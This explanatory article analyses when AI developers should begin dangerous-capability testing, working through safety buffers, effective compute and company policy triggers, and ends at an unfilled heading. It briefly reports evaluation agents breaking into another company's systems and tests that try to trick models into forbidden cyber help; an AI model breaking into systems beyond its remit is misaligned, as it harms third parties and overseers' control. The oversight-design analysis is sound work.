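# When to Start Testing AI Models for Dangerous Capabilities Before Release

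## Release dates, capability thresholds and the stages of building a model

Dangerous-capability testing means checking, before a company puts its AI model to wider use, whether the model could help people cause severe harm or cause it without a person directing it. Most testing covers cyberattacks, the automation of AI research and help with biological weapons. Companies began to promise such tests in writing in September 2023, and at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen agreed to publish their rules. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies, nine of which covered when or how often to test, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of the policies.

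An assessment is only useful if it finishes while somebody can still act on the result. A thorough assessment takes time, and if the result is bad, the company needs more time to build safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or better protection against theft of the model. The lead time is the period between the start of an assessment and the event it should precede, which can be the model's release or the point when the model becomes capable enough to need stronger protection.

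### From pretraining to later upgrades

Development starts with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the model huge amounts of text, images and other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer saves copies of the model during pretraining, called checkpoints, and testers can examine any of them. A freshly pretrained model tends to continue text rather than follow instructions, so it will look less able than it is unless testers first train it further. In version 2.2 of its policy (since replaced), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, required at least enough fine-tuning for the model to follow instructions, use tools and seldom refuse. Work of this kind, which brings out a model's full ability, is called elicitation.

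Post-training comes next. The developer trains the model further on worked examples, or uses reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications, so there are many points at which they could test for dangerous capabilities. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. After post-training, developers still add scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and pursue goals over many steps.

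A developer's staff often use a model before anyone outside the company can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats this internal deployment as a stage between research and external deployment, with its own protections. Internal use can also cause harm, and according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), the amount depends partly on how much more capable the model is than those already available to the public.

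External deployment can happen in steps. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers in November 2026 and planned to widen access over the following weeks. General release makes a model available to ordinary customers, either on the company's own servers or as a file that anyone can download. The model continues to change after release. OpenAI noted in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

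A tester can examine the model at each of these stages, but how much the developer can still do about the results depends on the stage.

| Stage at which a bad result arrives | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Stop or shrink the run; improve security before the model is finished |
| Post-training | Hold back further training; train the model to refuse; start building filters; move the release |
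| Internal deployment | Cut staff access and tools; add monitoring; move the release |
| Limited release | Keep access from widening; withdraw it from a known list of customers |
| General release on the company's servers | Tighten filters, remove features or withdraw the model, with any harm already done |
| General release as a download | Warn users and withhold the next version; existing copies stay in circulation |
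| Later upgrade | Withhold the upgrade and keep the older version in service |

OpenAI went through the middle stages in this table in the summer of 2026. On 7 August it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that an unreleased model, Astra, had done well enough in tests that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability, the highest level in its safety policy. Astra was still in development, so OpenAI could suspend internal work with it that did not meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment, and a longer hold on the largest planned run. The Astra tests were one reason, but the two-week pause also followed a July cyber evaluation in which OpenAI's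 agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. If a company found that a model might have "Critical" cyber ability only after general release, it could only pause the training of the model's successors.

### Capability evaluations and capability thresholds

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) defines an evaluation as an assessment of an AI system's output in a specific context and under specific constraints, usually for a specific purpose. A capability evaluation tests what the model can do. In the paper's simple cybersecurity example, the tester gives the model program code with a flaw. Exploiting the flaw gives the model access to a hidden piece of text, and it passes if it submits that text.

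The results of even this small test are hard to interpret. If the flaw was in the training data, the model may be reciting a known attack. If the model can search the web, it may look the attack up. If the tester cuts off internet access to prevent this, the test no longer resembles the situation of a real attacker, who has that access.

OpenAI ran into the first of these problems with Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but partly discounts the score because the model might have seen the answers. OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. It also had experts direct the model at a hardened browser and operating system, where Astra found unknown flaws and chained them into working attacks. The verdict therefore rested on a sequence of tests, some of which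 OpenAI had to build along the way, and a schedule has to leave time for building and running them.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer considers stronger safeguards necessary. For example, a model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

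That definition doesn't include a test score, so people have to judge whether the scores are sufficient evidence of "many" systems and whether those systems were "hardened". Gekker and colleagues want thresholds that experts can measure conveniently, that correspond closely to a real threat, and that the experts can agree on once the results are in. They would have people argue about how to interpret the results while the test is still being designed. This is also good advice for scheduling, because a dispute that begins after the scores arrive uses up lead time.

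### Capability and risk

Capability is what a model can do. Risk combines how likely harm is with how severe it would be, a definition that *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes from technical standards. The same model can pose a high or a low risk depending on who can use it and what obstacles they face. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards and on how the developers test them.

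Other industries set limits on risk directly. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An equivalent for AI might cap how much a model increases the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Koessler and colleagues consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds, but they think current estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to base decisions on. They recommend that companies use risk limits to help choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions.

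On 1 September, OpenAI announced both that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. Part of the case was that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The filters and monitors behind the model would have to catch the rest, about one request in twelve. OpenAI itself judged that those layers were enough. It released Astra broadly soon afterwards, and its *Safety overview* for the launch describes Astra as the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level.

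Testers can measure capability as soon as they have a checkpoint, but they can judge risk with some confidence only after the safeguards exist and somebody has tried to break them. A lead time that covers only the capability tests is therefore too short.

### Counting back from a release or from a threshold

A planned release is the easier event to schedule tests around, because the developer controls the date and can delay the release if the tests overrun. OpenAI announced that Astra was coming soon but declined to name a day, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). By 30 November 2026, Anthropic had gone further. It had paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November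 to January.

A developer that controls the date can still lose ground to competitors by delaying. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei calling the six weeks "substantial", given that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This pressure gives a developer a reason to plan for short tests.

The other event is a model crossing a capability threshold. The developer knows the threshold in advance but not when a model will reach it. OpenAI had published its Critical threshold long before August 2026, but its announcement about Astra refers to evaluations from "the past few days" and a conclusion reached the night before. Astra may have had the ability before OpenAI discovered it, at an earlier checkpoint that nobody had tested as hard.

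The event that sets the deadline depends on what the threshold requires. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the lower threshold, High, needs adequate safeguards before deployment, so developers can schedule them by counting back from the release date. A model at the higher threshold, Critical, also needs safeguards during development, whether or not a release is planned, so that deadline passes before the model is ready to launch. A model can also be released below a threshold and cross it months later because of an upgrade or better tools.

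### Effective compute

Nobody knows in advance when a model will cross a capability threshold, so developers look for a measure they can know beforehand that rises roughly with ability. They usually choose training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Koessler and colleagues call it a very imperfect proxy for risk, but one that is easy to measure and to forecast early in development.

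Raw compute misses half the story, because algorithms improve as well. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk on the pace of AI progress, describes algorithmic efficiency as the ability to train an equally capable model with less compute than before. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying them:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency, both relative to a reference model

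Suppose a company has thoroughly tested one model and uses it as the reference. It trains the next model with twice the compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient. The new model has 2 × 3 = 6 times the effective compute of the old one. It should be about as capable as a model trained with the old algorithms on six times the compute, but this doesn't mean it is six times as capable.

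Whether a company measures raw or effective compute can decide whether it tests a model. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy treated a fourfold rise in effective compute as one sign that a model might need a new comprehensive assessment. The model in the example easily passes that threshold, even though its raw compute only doubled.

Effective compute works least well for gains made after pretraining. The same Anthropic policy treated six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation as a separate reason to reassess a model. It used elapsed time because the company had no metric for how much those improvements added. This is a large gap, since so much progress now comes from post-training.

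### Testing too early and testing too late

A test that runs too early examines a weaker model than the one the company releases. In the example above, a checkpoint from halfway through the new pretraining run has used one of the two units of compute, so it has three times the reference model's effective compute instead of six. It has also had no post-training and has none of the tools that customers will get. A reassuring result from that checkpoint may therefore not hold for the released model. Even for finished models, OpenAI's policy treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in the world.

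Even an accurate test can come too late for the company to act on the result. The company must then postpone the release at short notice or go ahead without the safeguards it promised. If the threshold applies during development, postponing the release does not help, because the unprotected model already exists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades company policies, gave Google DeepMind 10% for evaluation frequency and criticised it for letting the timing depend on noticing a jump in capability. The jump may be larger than the safeguards can handle by the time anyone notices it.

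Astra gives a rough idea of how long it takes to get safeguards ready. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were good enough for release 25 days after its first warning, and it delayed parts of development and release in between. It had already been strengthening its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, when it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, so a developer reaching its first threshold should probably expect to need longer.

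Moving a single test earlier or later reduces one error but increases the other, so companies plan several tests. Microsoft, for instance, has committed to quick checks during pretraining, after pretraining and before deployment, with a deeper assessment for any model that shows frontier capabilities. An early check can also allow for later gains in capability if its warning level is set below the threshold, by a margin known as a safety buffer.

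## Calculating how early testing must begin

A capability test measures a model on one date, but development continues afterwards, and months may pass before anyone tests as thoroughly again. If a developer sets its alarm at the capability threshold, it will usually find out late that a model has reached the threshold, and it will still have to build the safeguards. The developer therefore has to set the alarm at a lower level of capability. The safety buffer is the distance between that level and the threshold.

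Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) describes "early warning evaluations," each with an alert threshold set low enough to flag a model that might cross the capability threshold before the next round of tests.

### What the buffer has to cover

The buffer has to be wide enough for an unlucky sequence of events. A model scores just below the alert threshold, so the developer continues developing it. By the next test, the model is well above the threshold, but nobody knows this until the test is over. Building safeguards takes more time, and the model may keep improving while that happens. The testers may also have missed some of what it can do.

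The condition below combines these parts. It is an illustration made for this text and doesn't come from any company's policy.

b ≥ k × g^((d + m)/12) × e

- b is the buffer: the effective compute at the capability threshold divided by the effective compute at which the alarm sounds.
- k is the growth in effective compute that the developer allows between one test and the next.
- g is the growth in effective compute over a year.
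- d is the number of months that testing takes.
- m is the number of months that building the safeguards takes.
- e is the allowance for abilities the testers failed to bring out and for gains from later post-training. If e is 2, the model may turn out to perform like one with twice its effective compute.

Suppose a developer tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which grows tenfold a year. Testing takes one month and building safeguards takes three. Assume also, optimistically, that the testers miss nothing and nobody improves the model after training, so e is 1. The growth rate is close to the one in a hypothetical from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), where compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a ninefold rise.

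Set the effective compute at the alarm level to 1. A model just below that level escapes the alarm at the first test. It has reached 4 when the next test begins, 4.8 when the result arrives a month later, and 8.6 when the safeguards are ready:

4 × 10^(4/12) × 1 ≈ 8.6

The threshold has to be at least that far above the alarm level. A sixfold buffer is too small, because the model would cross the threshold about five weeks after the test result, with nearly two months of work on the safeguards still to do.

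The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the example | Smallest sufficient buffer |
|---|---|
| No change | 8.6 |
| The developer tests at every doubling of effective compute | 4.3 |
| Safeguards take six months to build | 15.3 |
| The model performs as if it had twice its effective compute | 17.2 |
| Effective compute grows 81-fold in a year | 17.3 |

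Testing twice as often halves the buffer but adds a lot of work. At tenfold annual growth, effective compute doubles every 3.6 months, so a team that tests at each doubling and needs a month for each test would spend more than a quarter of its time testing.

The last row shows the effect of a forecast error. The condition has no separate symbol for this error because it enters through g, which nobody knows in advance. The figure of 81 also comes from Anthropic's hypothetical. If progress doubles in speed, two years of ninefold growth fit into one. A developer that planned for ninefold growth would have set its buffer at 8.3, less than half of what it needed.

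An annual rate can also understate how fast effective compute grows during a single training run. Suppose a three-month run uses its compute at a steady pace and ends with ten times the effective compute of the previous model. The run passes the previous model's level after nine days and reaches four times that level after 36. A one-month test that starts on day 36 will end when the run is at 7.3 times that level, rather than the 4.8 times calculated from the annual rate. A developer that keeps training during tests should base its calculation on the growth it expects in those weeks.

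### Stopping development during the tests

A developer can shrink the buffer by pausing. If it stops improving the model when the test begins, and resumes only when the safeguards are ready, nothing grows during those d + m months. The exponent in the condition becomes zero, the growth term becomes 1, and only this remains:

b ≥ k × e

In the example, a fourfold buffer would then be enough. If the developer keeps training during the test and stops only when the alarm sounds, it still has to allow for the month of testing, so it needs a 4.8-fold buffer.

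The pause has to include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and work on tools as well as pretraining. Even a complete pause doesn't remove e, because customers may find better ways to use a version already on sale, and a thief with a copy could train it further. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic wanted headroom in case somebody modified a model through its fine-tuning service, or stole it, in the months after testing, and added that such effects are very difficult to estimate.

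Pausing is expensive, so a developer may be tempted to assume a pause when it sets the buffer, then continue development when a test triggers the alarm. In the example, the buffer would then be too small by a factor of about 2.2. By December 2025, eight of the twelve policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* set conditions for halting development. In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

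### Turning the buffer into dates and test scores

A project plan needs dates, and the same reasoning gives one:

start date = forecast crossing date − (interval between tests + testing + building safeguards + elicitation allowance + forecast error)

Suppose a developer expects a model to cross a threshold on 1 December 2028 and tests every three months. The developer allows one month for testing, three for building safeguards, two for abilities the testers may have missed, and three in case the model crosses the threshold earlier than forecast. With the three months between tests, this adds up to twelve months, so testing has to begin by 1 December 2027.

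If the model scores just below the alert threshold on that day, the next test starts on 1 March 2028. The result arrives on 1 April and the safeguards are ready on 1 July. That leaves five months before the forecast crossing, the full margin the developer set aside for missed abilities and a late forecast.

The sum is smaller when the safeguards are due only at release. The developer can leave out the interval and the forecast error because it can schedule a dedicated test and postpone the release if necessary. The four months of testing and building make up most of the remaining time.

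A developer can also convert a buffer in effective compute into months if it has an estimate of growth. At tenfold growth a year, a sixfold buffer lasts 9.3 months. The 8.6-fold buffer lasts 11.2 months, which covers 7.2 months between tests, one month of testing and three months of building.

Testers see scores rather than effective compute, so the developer also has to choose a score for the alert threshold. It could run the test on older models whose effective compute it knows to see how quickly the score rises. Suppose experts judge that a score of 80% corresponds to the capability threshold, and the score has risen ten percentage points with each doubling of effective compute. A buffer of 8.6 is about 3.1 doublings, or 31 percentage points, which puts the alert threshold at 49%.

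If the score went up by 25 points per doubling instead, the alert threshold would be about 2%, and the testers could hardly tell a warning from a chance result. The developer would then need an easier test, on which scores start to rise sooner.

### The buffers that Anthropic and Google DeepMind chose

Under version 1.0 of its policy, released in September 2023, Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including in the middle of a training run. It aimed for a sixfold buffer so that training could safely continue during the tests. It would also test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools.

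With tests at every fourfold increase, a sixfold buffer leaves room for the model to grow by another factor of 1.5. At tenfold annual growth, that takes just over two months, well short of the four months in the example. But Anthropic also promised to pause training if the alarm sounded before its containment measures, mainly protection against theft, were ready. The model would not grow while those measures were being built, so the required buffer falls to 4.8-fold. On these assumptions, the sixfold buffer was large enough, with a margin of about a quarter for missed abilities and later upgrades.

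The three-month rule also helped. If effective compute grows at a steady tenfold a year, it rises only 1.8 times in three months, so this rule would have triggered a test well before the fourfold rule did.

Anthropic's policy omits much of the calculation, including a growth rate, the length of a test, an estimate of how long the safeguards would take, and how the test score was derived from the sixfold figure. The test for autonomous abilities was to use tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours, such as breaking into a flawed web service or planting a hidden behaviour in a small language model. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half of the tasks triggered the warning.

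The ten tries allowed for imperfect elicitation. A model that succeeds only 10% of the time has roughly a two-in-three chance of passing with ten tries, and Anthropic expected such a model could easily be made more reliable.

The 50% mark is harder to interpret because Anthropic used it for two purposes. Anthropic wrote in an appendix that it chose the mark to implement the safety buffer, but in the main text it used the same mark to define the ability that called for stronger protection. These definitions leave no distance between the alarm and the threshold. There was still some distance in practice, because the tasks were simpler than the full ability to survive and spread in the real world, which Anthropic tentatively placed one level higher. The list also had only five tasks, which Anthropic called placeholders. A model that learned a third task would have gone from 40% to 60%, so the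 score could not have shown a gradual approach to the alarm.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024. It still considered a precise buffer a worthwhile aim, but didn't think the science of evaluations was mature enough to determine its size. The same update lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six, because quarterly deadlines had led teams to favour frequent tests over more thorough ones. This was a reasonable trade, but a longer interval requires a larger buffer. At tenfold annual growth, a model gains a factor of 3.2 in six months. With four months of testing and building and no pause, the required buffer rises from 3.8 to 6.8.

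Instead of using the number, Anthropic's staff had to show, under version 2.2 from May 2025, that a model was unlikely to reach any threshold without surprising advances in post-training. If they couldn't, the company would treat the threshold as crossed. Anthropic wanted the testing and the decision to take about a month, and it asked for informal forecasts of how the model's results would change by the next round.

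Anthropic could also shorten the interval between tests when a model tested just below a threshold, by allowing less than the usual fourfold increase in effective compute before the safeguards were in place. For example, if the threshold is three times the model's current effective compute, and testing and building take four months while effective compute grows tenfold a year, then under the condition the next test has to begin before effective compute has grown by a factor of 1.4, which takes less than two months.

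Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, is organised around reports. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

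Anthropic also changed its commitment to pause, which may affect the size of the buffer more than the missing number does. It now commits to delaying development only in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors or when they can all make a strong case that they have contained the risk. In other cases it says only that it would strongly consider a pause. Planners can no longer assume that growth will stop when a test gives a warning, so the calculation must again include the months needed to build safeguards.

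Google DeepMind began with a wider interval. In version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, the company aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute, which it estimated as a model 2 to 2.5 times as large, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. According to a footnote, the company would create a buffer by designing tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress, of the threshold.

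The buffer was therefore about equal to the interval between tests. This is just enough if development stops during testing and the testers miss nothing. If training continues through a one-month test at tenfold annual growth, the required buffer is 7.3, even when the developer pauses as soon as the alarm sounds. Without any pause, it is 12.9, given the same three months for safeguards. Being "confident" that a model will pass in time may imply extra margin, but the footnote gives no figure.

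If the alarm came before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause development or deployment, or take other steps such as designing more precise tests. More precise tests can show that a model is further from the threshold than it seemed, but they don't stop the model from getting closer.

Version 2.0, from February 2025, introduced the term "alert threshold" and dropped both numbers. Google DeepMind said it would test its most powerful models "regularly", and that it might test more often or move the alert threshold if progress became too fast for the buffer. Both responses work, because more frequent testing makes k smaller and a lower alert threshold makes b larger. But without a number for the buffer or the rate of progress, an outsider can't tell when either is due. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends safety margins because dangerous capabilities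 could arise unexpectedly, and finds that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them.

Google DeepMind (2025) kept early warning evaluations as the core of version 3, published that September. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these prompt an assessment and proportionate safeguards once a risk becomes significant but before the model reaches the main threshold. This can reduce the lead time needed, since m and the buffer are both smaller if some safeguards are already in place when the main warning comes.

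### Whether effective compute can carry a buffer

The calculation depends on effective compute, which developers don't know how to measure well. In 2023 Anthropic proposed tracking it through general measures, such as how well a model predicts unseen text. By 2025 it planned to use a weighted mix of datasets more closely related to the dangerous abilities, in fields such as coding and science. Anthropic called this an open research question and said it might replace the metric. The two methods may give different answers for the same model, because a model can improve faster at coding than at predicting text in general.

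Errors of this kind directly affect the calculated buffer. Suppose the developer in the example measures a fourfold increase in effective compute, but the model's relevant ability has improved as much as it would from a sixfold increase. The required buffer is then 12.9, so the 8.6 that looked sufficient is too small. Gains from post-training, which effective compute captures poorly, can add to the error.

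Calendar time is the simplest substitute. Everyone can agree on when three months have passed, and months are the natural unit for safeguards, which take staff time to build. But a fixed number of months covers more progress when progress speeds up. At ninefold annual growth, a sixfold buffer lasts 9.8 months. At 81-fold growth it lasts 4.9 months, so a team that had always allowed eight months would be too late.

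In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume that general capabilities won't make large jumps as long as compute and research effort increase gradually. They deliberately make no assumption about how much progress can happen in a month, because AI systems that automate research could speed it up enormously. If they are right, effective compute is a better unit than months for deciding when to test. But safeguards still take months to build, so a developer also has to estimate how fast effective compute will grow.

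Test scores avoid some of these difficulties because they measure dangerous abilities more directly and reflect post-training gains if the tested version includes them. Shah and colleagues map each capability threshold to a measurable score and prepare safeguards based on forecasts of when a model will reach that score. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy from a non-profit that specialises in evaluating AI models, starts with cheap preliminary tests. Developers whose models are behind the frontier use a general capability threshold and "pre-hazard" thresholds, and separate hazardous-capability thresholds apply later.

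A score is little help in estimating how far a model is from the threshold unless testers also know how earlier models scored. A rise from 40% to 50% might represent two months of progress or ten. A new test has no record of earlier scores, and an old one may be too easy. When a model gets a perfect score, testers can't tell how far it is from the threshold. Scores also depend on elicitation. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a model that refuses requests or is still in training may score below its real ability.

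Both companies' first policies required a test when either effective compute or elapsed time reached a set limit. Using both measures protects against an error in one of them. A developer could add a third measure, the score on an automated test that takes few resources to run, and should then start testing on the earliest date that any of the three gives.

A more cautious rule produces more false alarms about models that are far from the threshold. These can cause a needless pause or months of work on safeguards that are not yet needed. Anthropic planned for this in 2023. If an alarm led to a pause and further study showed that the buffer had been larger than sixfold, the company could write new tests and resume training. It first had to confirm that the model was not close to posing the risks of the next level, and its board had to approve the policy change.

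## Events that start an assessment under company policies

The calculation above gives a latest date for starting. Company policies usually name an event instead, such as a fourfold rise in effective compute, the end of a training run or the passing of six months. METR collected these rules in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The rules below were in force in December 2025 unless another date is given. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised theirs.

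A developer wants to know whether a model has come close to a capability threshold since its last thorough test. Only another test can show this, so each rule for when to test relies on something easier to observe, and a model can become dangerous without triggering an assessment.

### Growth in effective compute and elapsed time

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set two limits on change since the last comprehensively assessed model: fourfold growth in effective compute and six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic considered further testing unnecessary for models below both limits. Naver, a South Korean internet company, tests its systems for loss-of-control risks every three months, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold.

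A compute trigger suits large training runs because the developer knows the planned compute before the run begins and can schedule the test accordingly. But it misses capability gains that need little compute, such as those from better tools or a well-chosen round of fine-tuning.

A trigger defined as a multiple needs a unit. Naver's sixfold increase in "performance" has no obvious meaning on a test where a model already scores 20%, because six times that score would exceed 100%. Naver suggests the amount of computing as an indicator. Anthropic defined its fourfold increase through automated tests in areas relevant to the risks, so someone had to convert test scores into effective compute before applying the rule.

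A calendar trigger avoids that conversion and also catches gains that nobody has measured. But under a six-month rule, a model that crosses a threshold in the first week after a test can go untested for almost half a year. If little has changed since the last test, the developer repeats the work for little benefit.

When a policy sets both a compute limit and a time limit, the growth rate determines which one is reached first. If effective compute grows smoothly, Anthropic's fourfold limit is reached before its six-month limit only when growth exceeds 16-fold a year. Naver's sixfold limit is reached before its quarterly test only when growth exceeds about 1,300-fold a year. At the tenfold annual growth assumed earlier, the time limits would trigger every assessment at both companies. The compute limits matter when growth is uneven, for example when a company finishes a much larger model between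 two scheduled tests.

If a developer compares each update only with the previous one, small increases can add up without triggering an assessment. For example, ten updates that each add 15% to effective compute will raise it about fourfold, but no single comparison will show more than a 15% increase. Anthropic avoided this problem by using the last comprehensively assessed model as the reference.

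### Benchmark scores and comparisons with other models

A company whose models are well behind the frontier may not want to run expensive tests at every stage. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, used a score on a general benchmark to decide when to begin. If a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, at the end of a training run, Magic had to add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy before substantial further development or public release.

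Magic's trigger is easy to check, but it measures general coding ability, which is a reasonable signal for cyberattacks and automated AI research but a poor one for biological weapons, which Magic also lists as a possible threat. A model trained on a lot of biology could be dangerous in that area even if it is bad at programming.

Magic's rule also takes effect earlier in the process than the others. The detailed tests may not exist yet when a model's score passes 50%, so the lead time has to include designing them. Magic promised to halt further development if the tests weren't ready by then. This makes the rule stricter than it looks, because the model can't keep improving while staff build the tests.

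G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, presumes that its model is below a capability threshold if the model scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below that threshold. Otherwise, G42 examines its model further.

This saves a smaller developer from repeating work that a larger one has already done. But the presumption depends on the outside assessment, so if the other company's testers missed an ability, G42 repeats the mistake. Two models with similar benchmark scores can also differ in the ability that matters, particularly if one has had specialised training. The comparison can go out of date too, because a finding that an outside model was safe with the tools available in January doesn't cover a G42 model with better tools in October.

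### Stages of development and changes in deployment

Triggers tied to a stage of development are the easiest to put into a project plan. Microsoft runs quick checks during pretraining, after pretraining and before deployment, and also at least every six months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. Meta runs its initial tests on a first checkpoint. Amazon tests during training and before deploying a new frontier model, then again before any major update that could meaningfully improve the model's abilities.

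These rules apply even if nobody expects a dangerous result, so a wrong forecast doesn't prevent an assessment. They work less well when development doesn't fall into clear stages. A team that improves a model every few weeks may never reach a point it would call the end of post-training. A first checkpoint may also be much weaker than the released model.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy required a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Later versions of the model needed another assessment if they had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". This requirement applied until the company retired the model or deployed a more capable one. The company looked for such gains with capability tests, including automated benchmarks. It might run these tests at the end of pretraining or post-training, and on several candidates for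 the same release.

A model can also become more dangerous even if the model itself doesn't change. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers significant changes in deployment conditions, such as letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or adding major features. Someone with the weights can remove the model's refusals and train it for a harmful task, so an assessment that assumed access through OpenAI's servers would no longer apply.

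The framework's general test is broader and applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks an existing report on safeguards doesn't address. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, as well as smaller updates and distilled models (cheaper models trained to imitate larger ones) with unexpectedly large gains. It also includes agents that only staff use, if they substantially advance the frontier. If a model might pose a severe risk during development, OpenAI is to assess a suitable checkpoint.

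As written, OpenAI's rule misses the fewest cases. But somebody has to judge what is plausible, and if they expect no gain from a small update and don't test it, an unexpected gain is hard to spot. The rule also responds mainly to changes OpenAI makes itself, although customers can build better tools around a model and criminals can become more skilled. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that ten of twelve companies' policies contained little or nothing about monitoring such outside changes.

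### Leaving the decision to an official

Under version 2.2, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, could order a comprehensive assessment even if a model was below both numerical limits. This covers cases nobody foresaw when writing the rule. For example, if a researcher noticed that a model had become much better at finding software flaws, the officer could order an assessment the same day.

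OpenAI gives a similar power to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. If automated tests suggest that a model may have reached or be approaching a Critical threshold, the group decides when to request a "deep dive", which can include attacks on the model by human experts and laboratory studies by outsiders.

An official can only react to information that reaches them, and may be under pressure to keep a release on schedule. Their influence also depends on what the policy would require without them. Anthropic's officer could add an assessment to those the policy already required based on numerical thresholds. OpenAI's committee decides whether the deeper testing happens at all, at least for models near the Critical level, so it can do nothing without breaking a rule.

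### How two-stage testing can fail

Most of these triggers start a lighter evaluation, and its result determines whether a comprehensive assessment follows. Microsoft calls this first stage a leading indicator assessment. Meta, G42 and OpenAI have similar arrangements, as did Anthropic under version 2.2 of its policy. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lets companies use lighter tests between full assessments.

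A developer can run an automated benchmark on every checkpoint, but bringing in biologists and security experts each time would cost too much. If the benchmark correctly identifies the models that need expert review, the experts can spend their time on those.

If the quick test misses a dangerous model, however, the developer never runs the comprehensive assessment, so the quality of that assessment makes no difference. Suppose the quick test flags 80% of the models that have reached a threshold, and the comprehensive assessment detects 95% of those it examines. Together they detect 76%. A perfect comprehensive assessment would raise this only to 80%, while a quick test that flagged 95% would raise it to about 90%. A developer in this position should improve the quick test first.

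The quick test is also the stage most likely to miss a dangerous capability, because developers save most of the elicitation work for later. Suppose a score of 50% triggers a comprehensive assessment and a model scores 40%, partly because it refuses some of the tasks and uses its tools badly. Two weeks of fine-tuning would raise its score to 60%, but that fine-tuning is part of the comprehensive assessment, which the developer skips because of the low score. The EU code allows the same problem, because its lighter tests don't have to meet its elicitation standards.

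A company can reduce this risk by sending doubtful cases to the second stage. G42's policy does this when preliminary tests "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability, at least for models that its comparison with outside models hasn't already cleared. Meta's policy calls for further tests only after a model has shown sufficient performance. If the first test is poor or its results are ambiguous, G42's wording leads to more testing than Meta's.

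Developers could also occasionally run a comprehensive assessment on a model that passed the quick test. This would take about a month of expert time, but without it a developer has no direct way to learn how many dangerous models the quick test misses.

### One model under four rules

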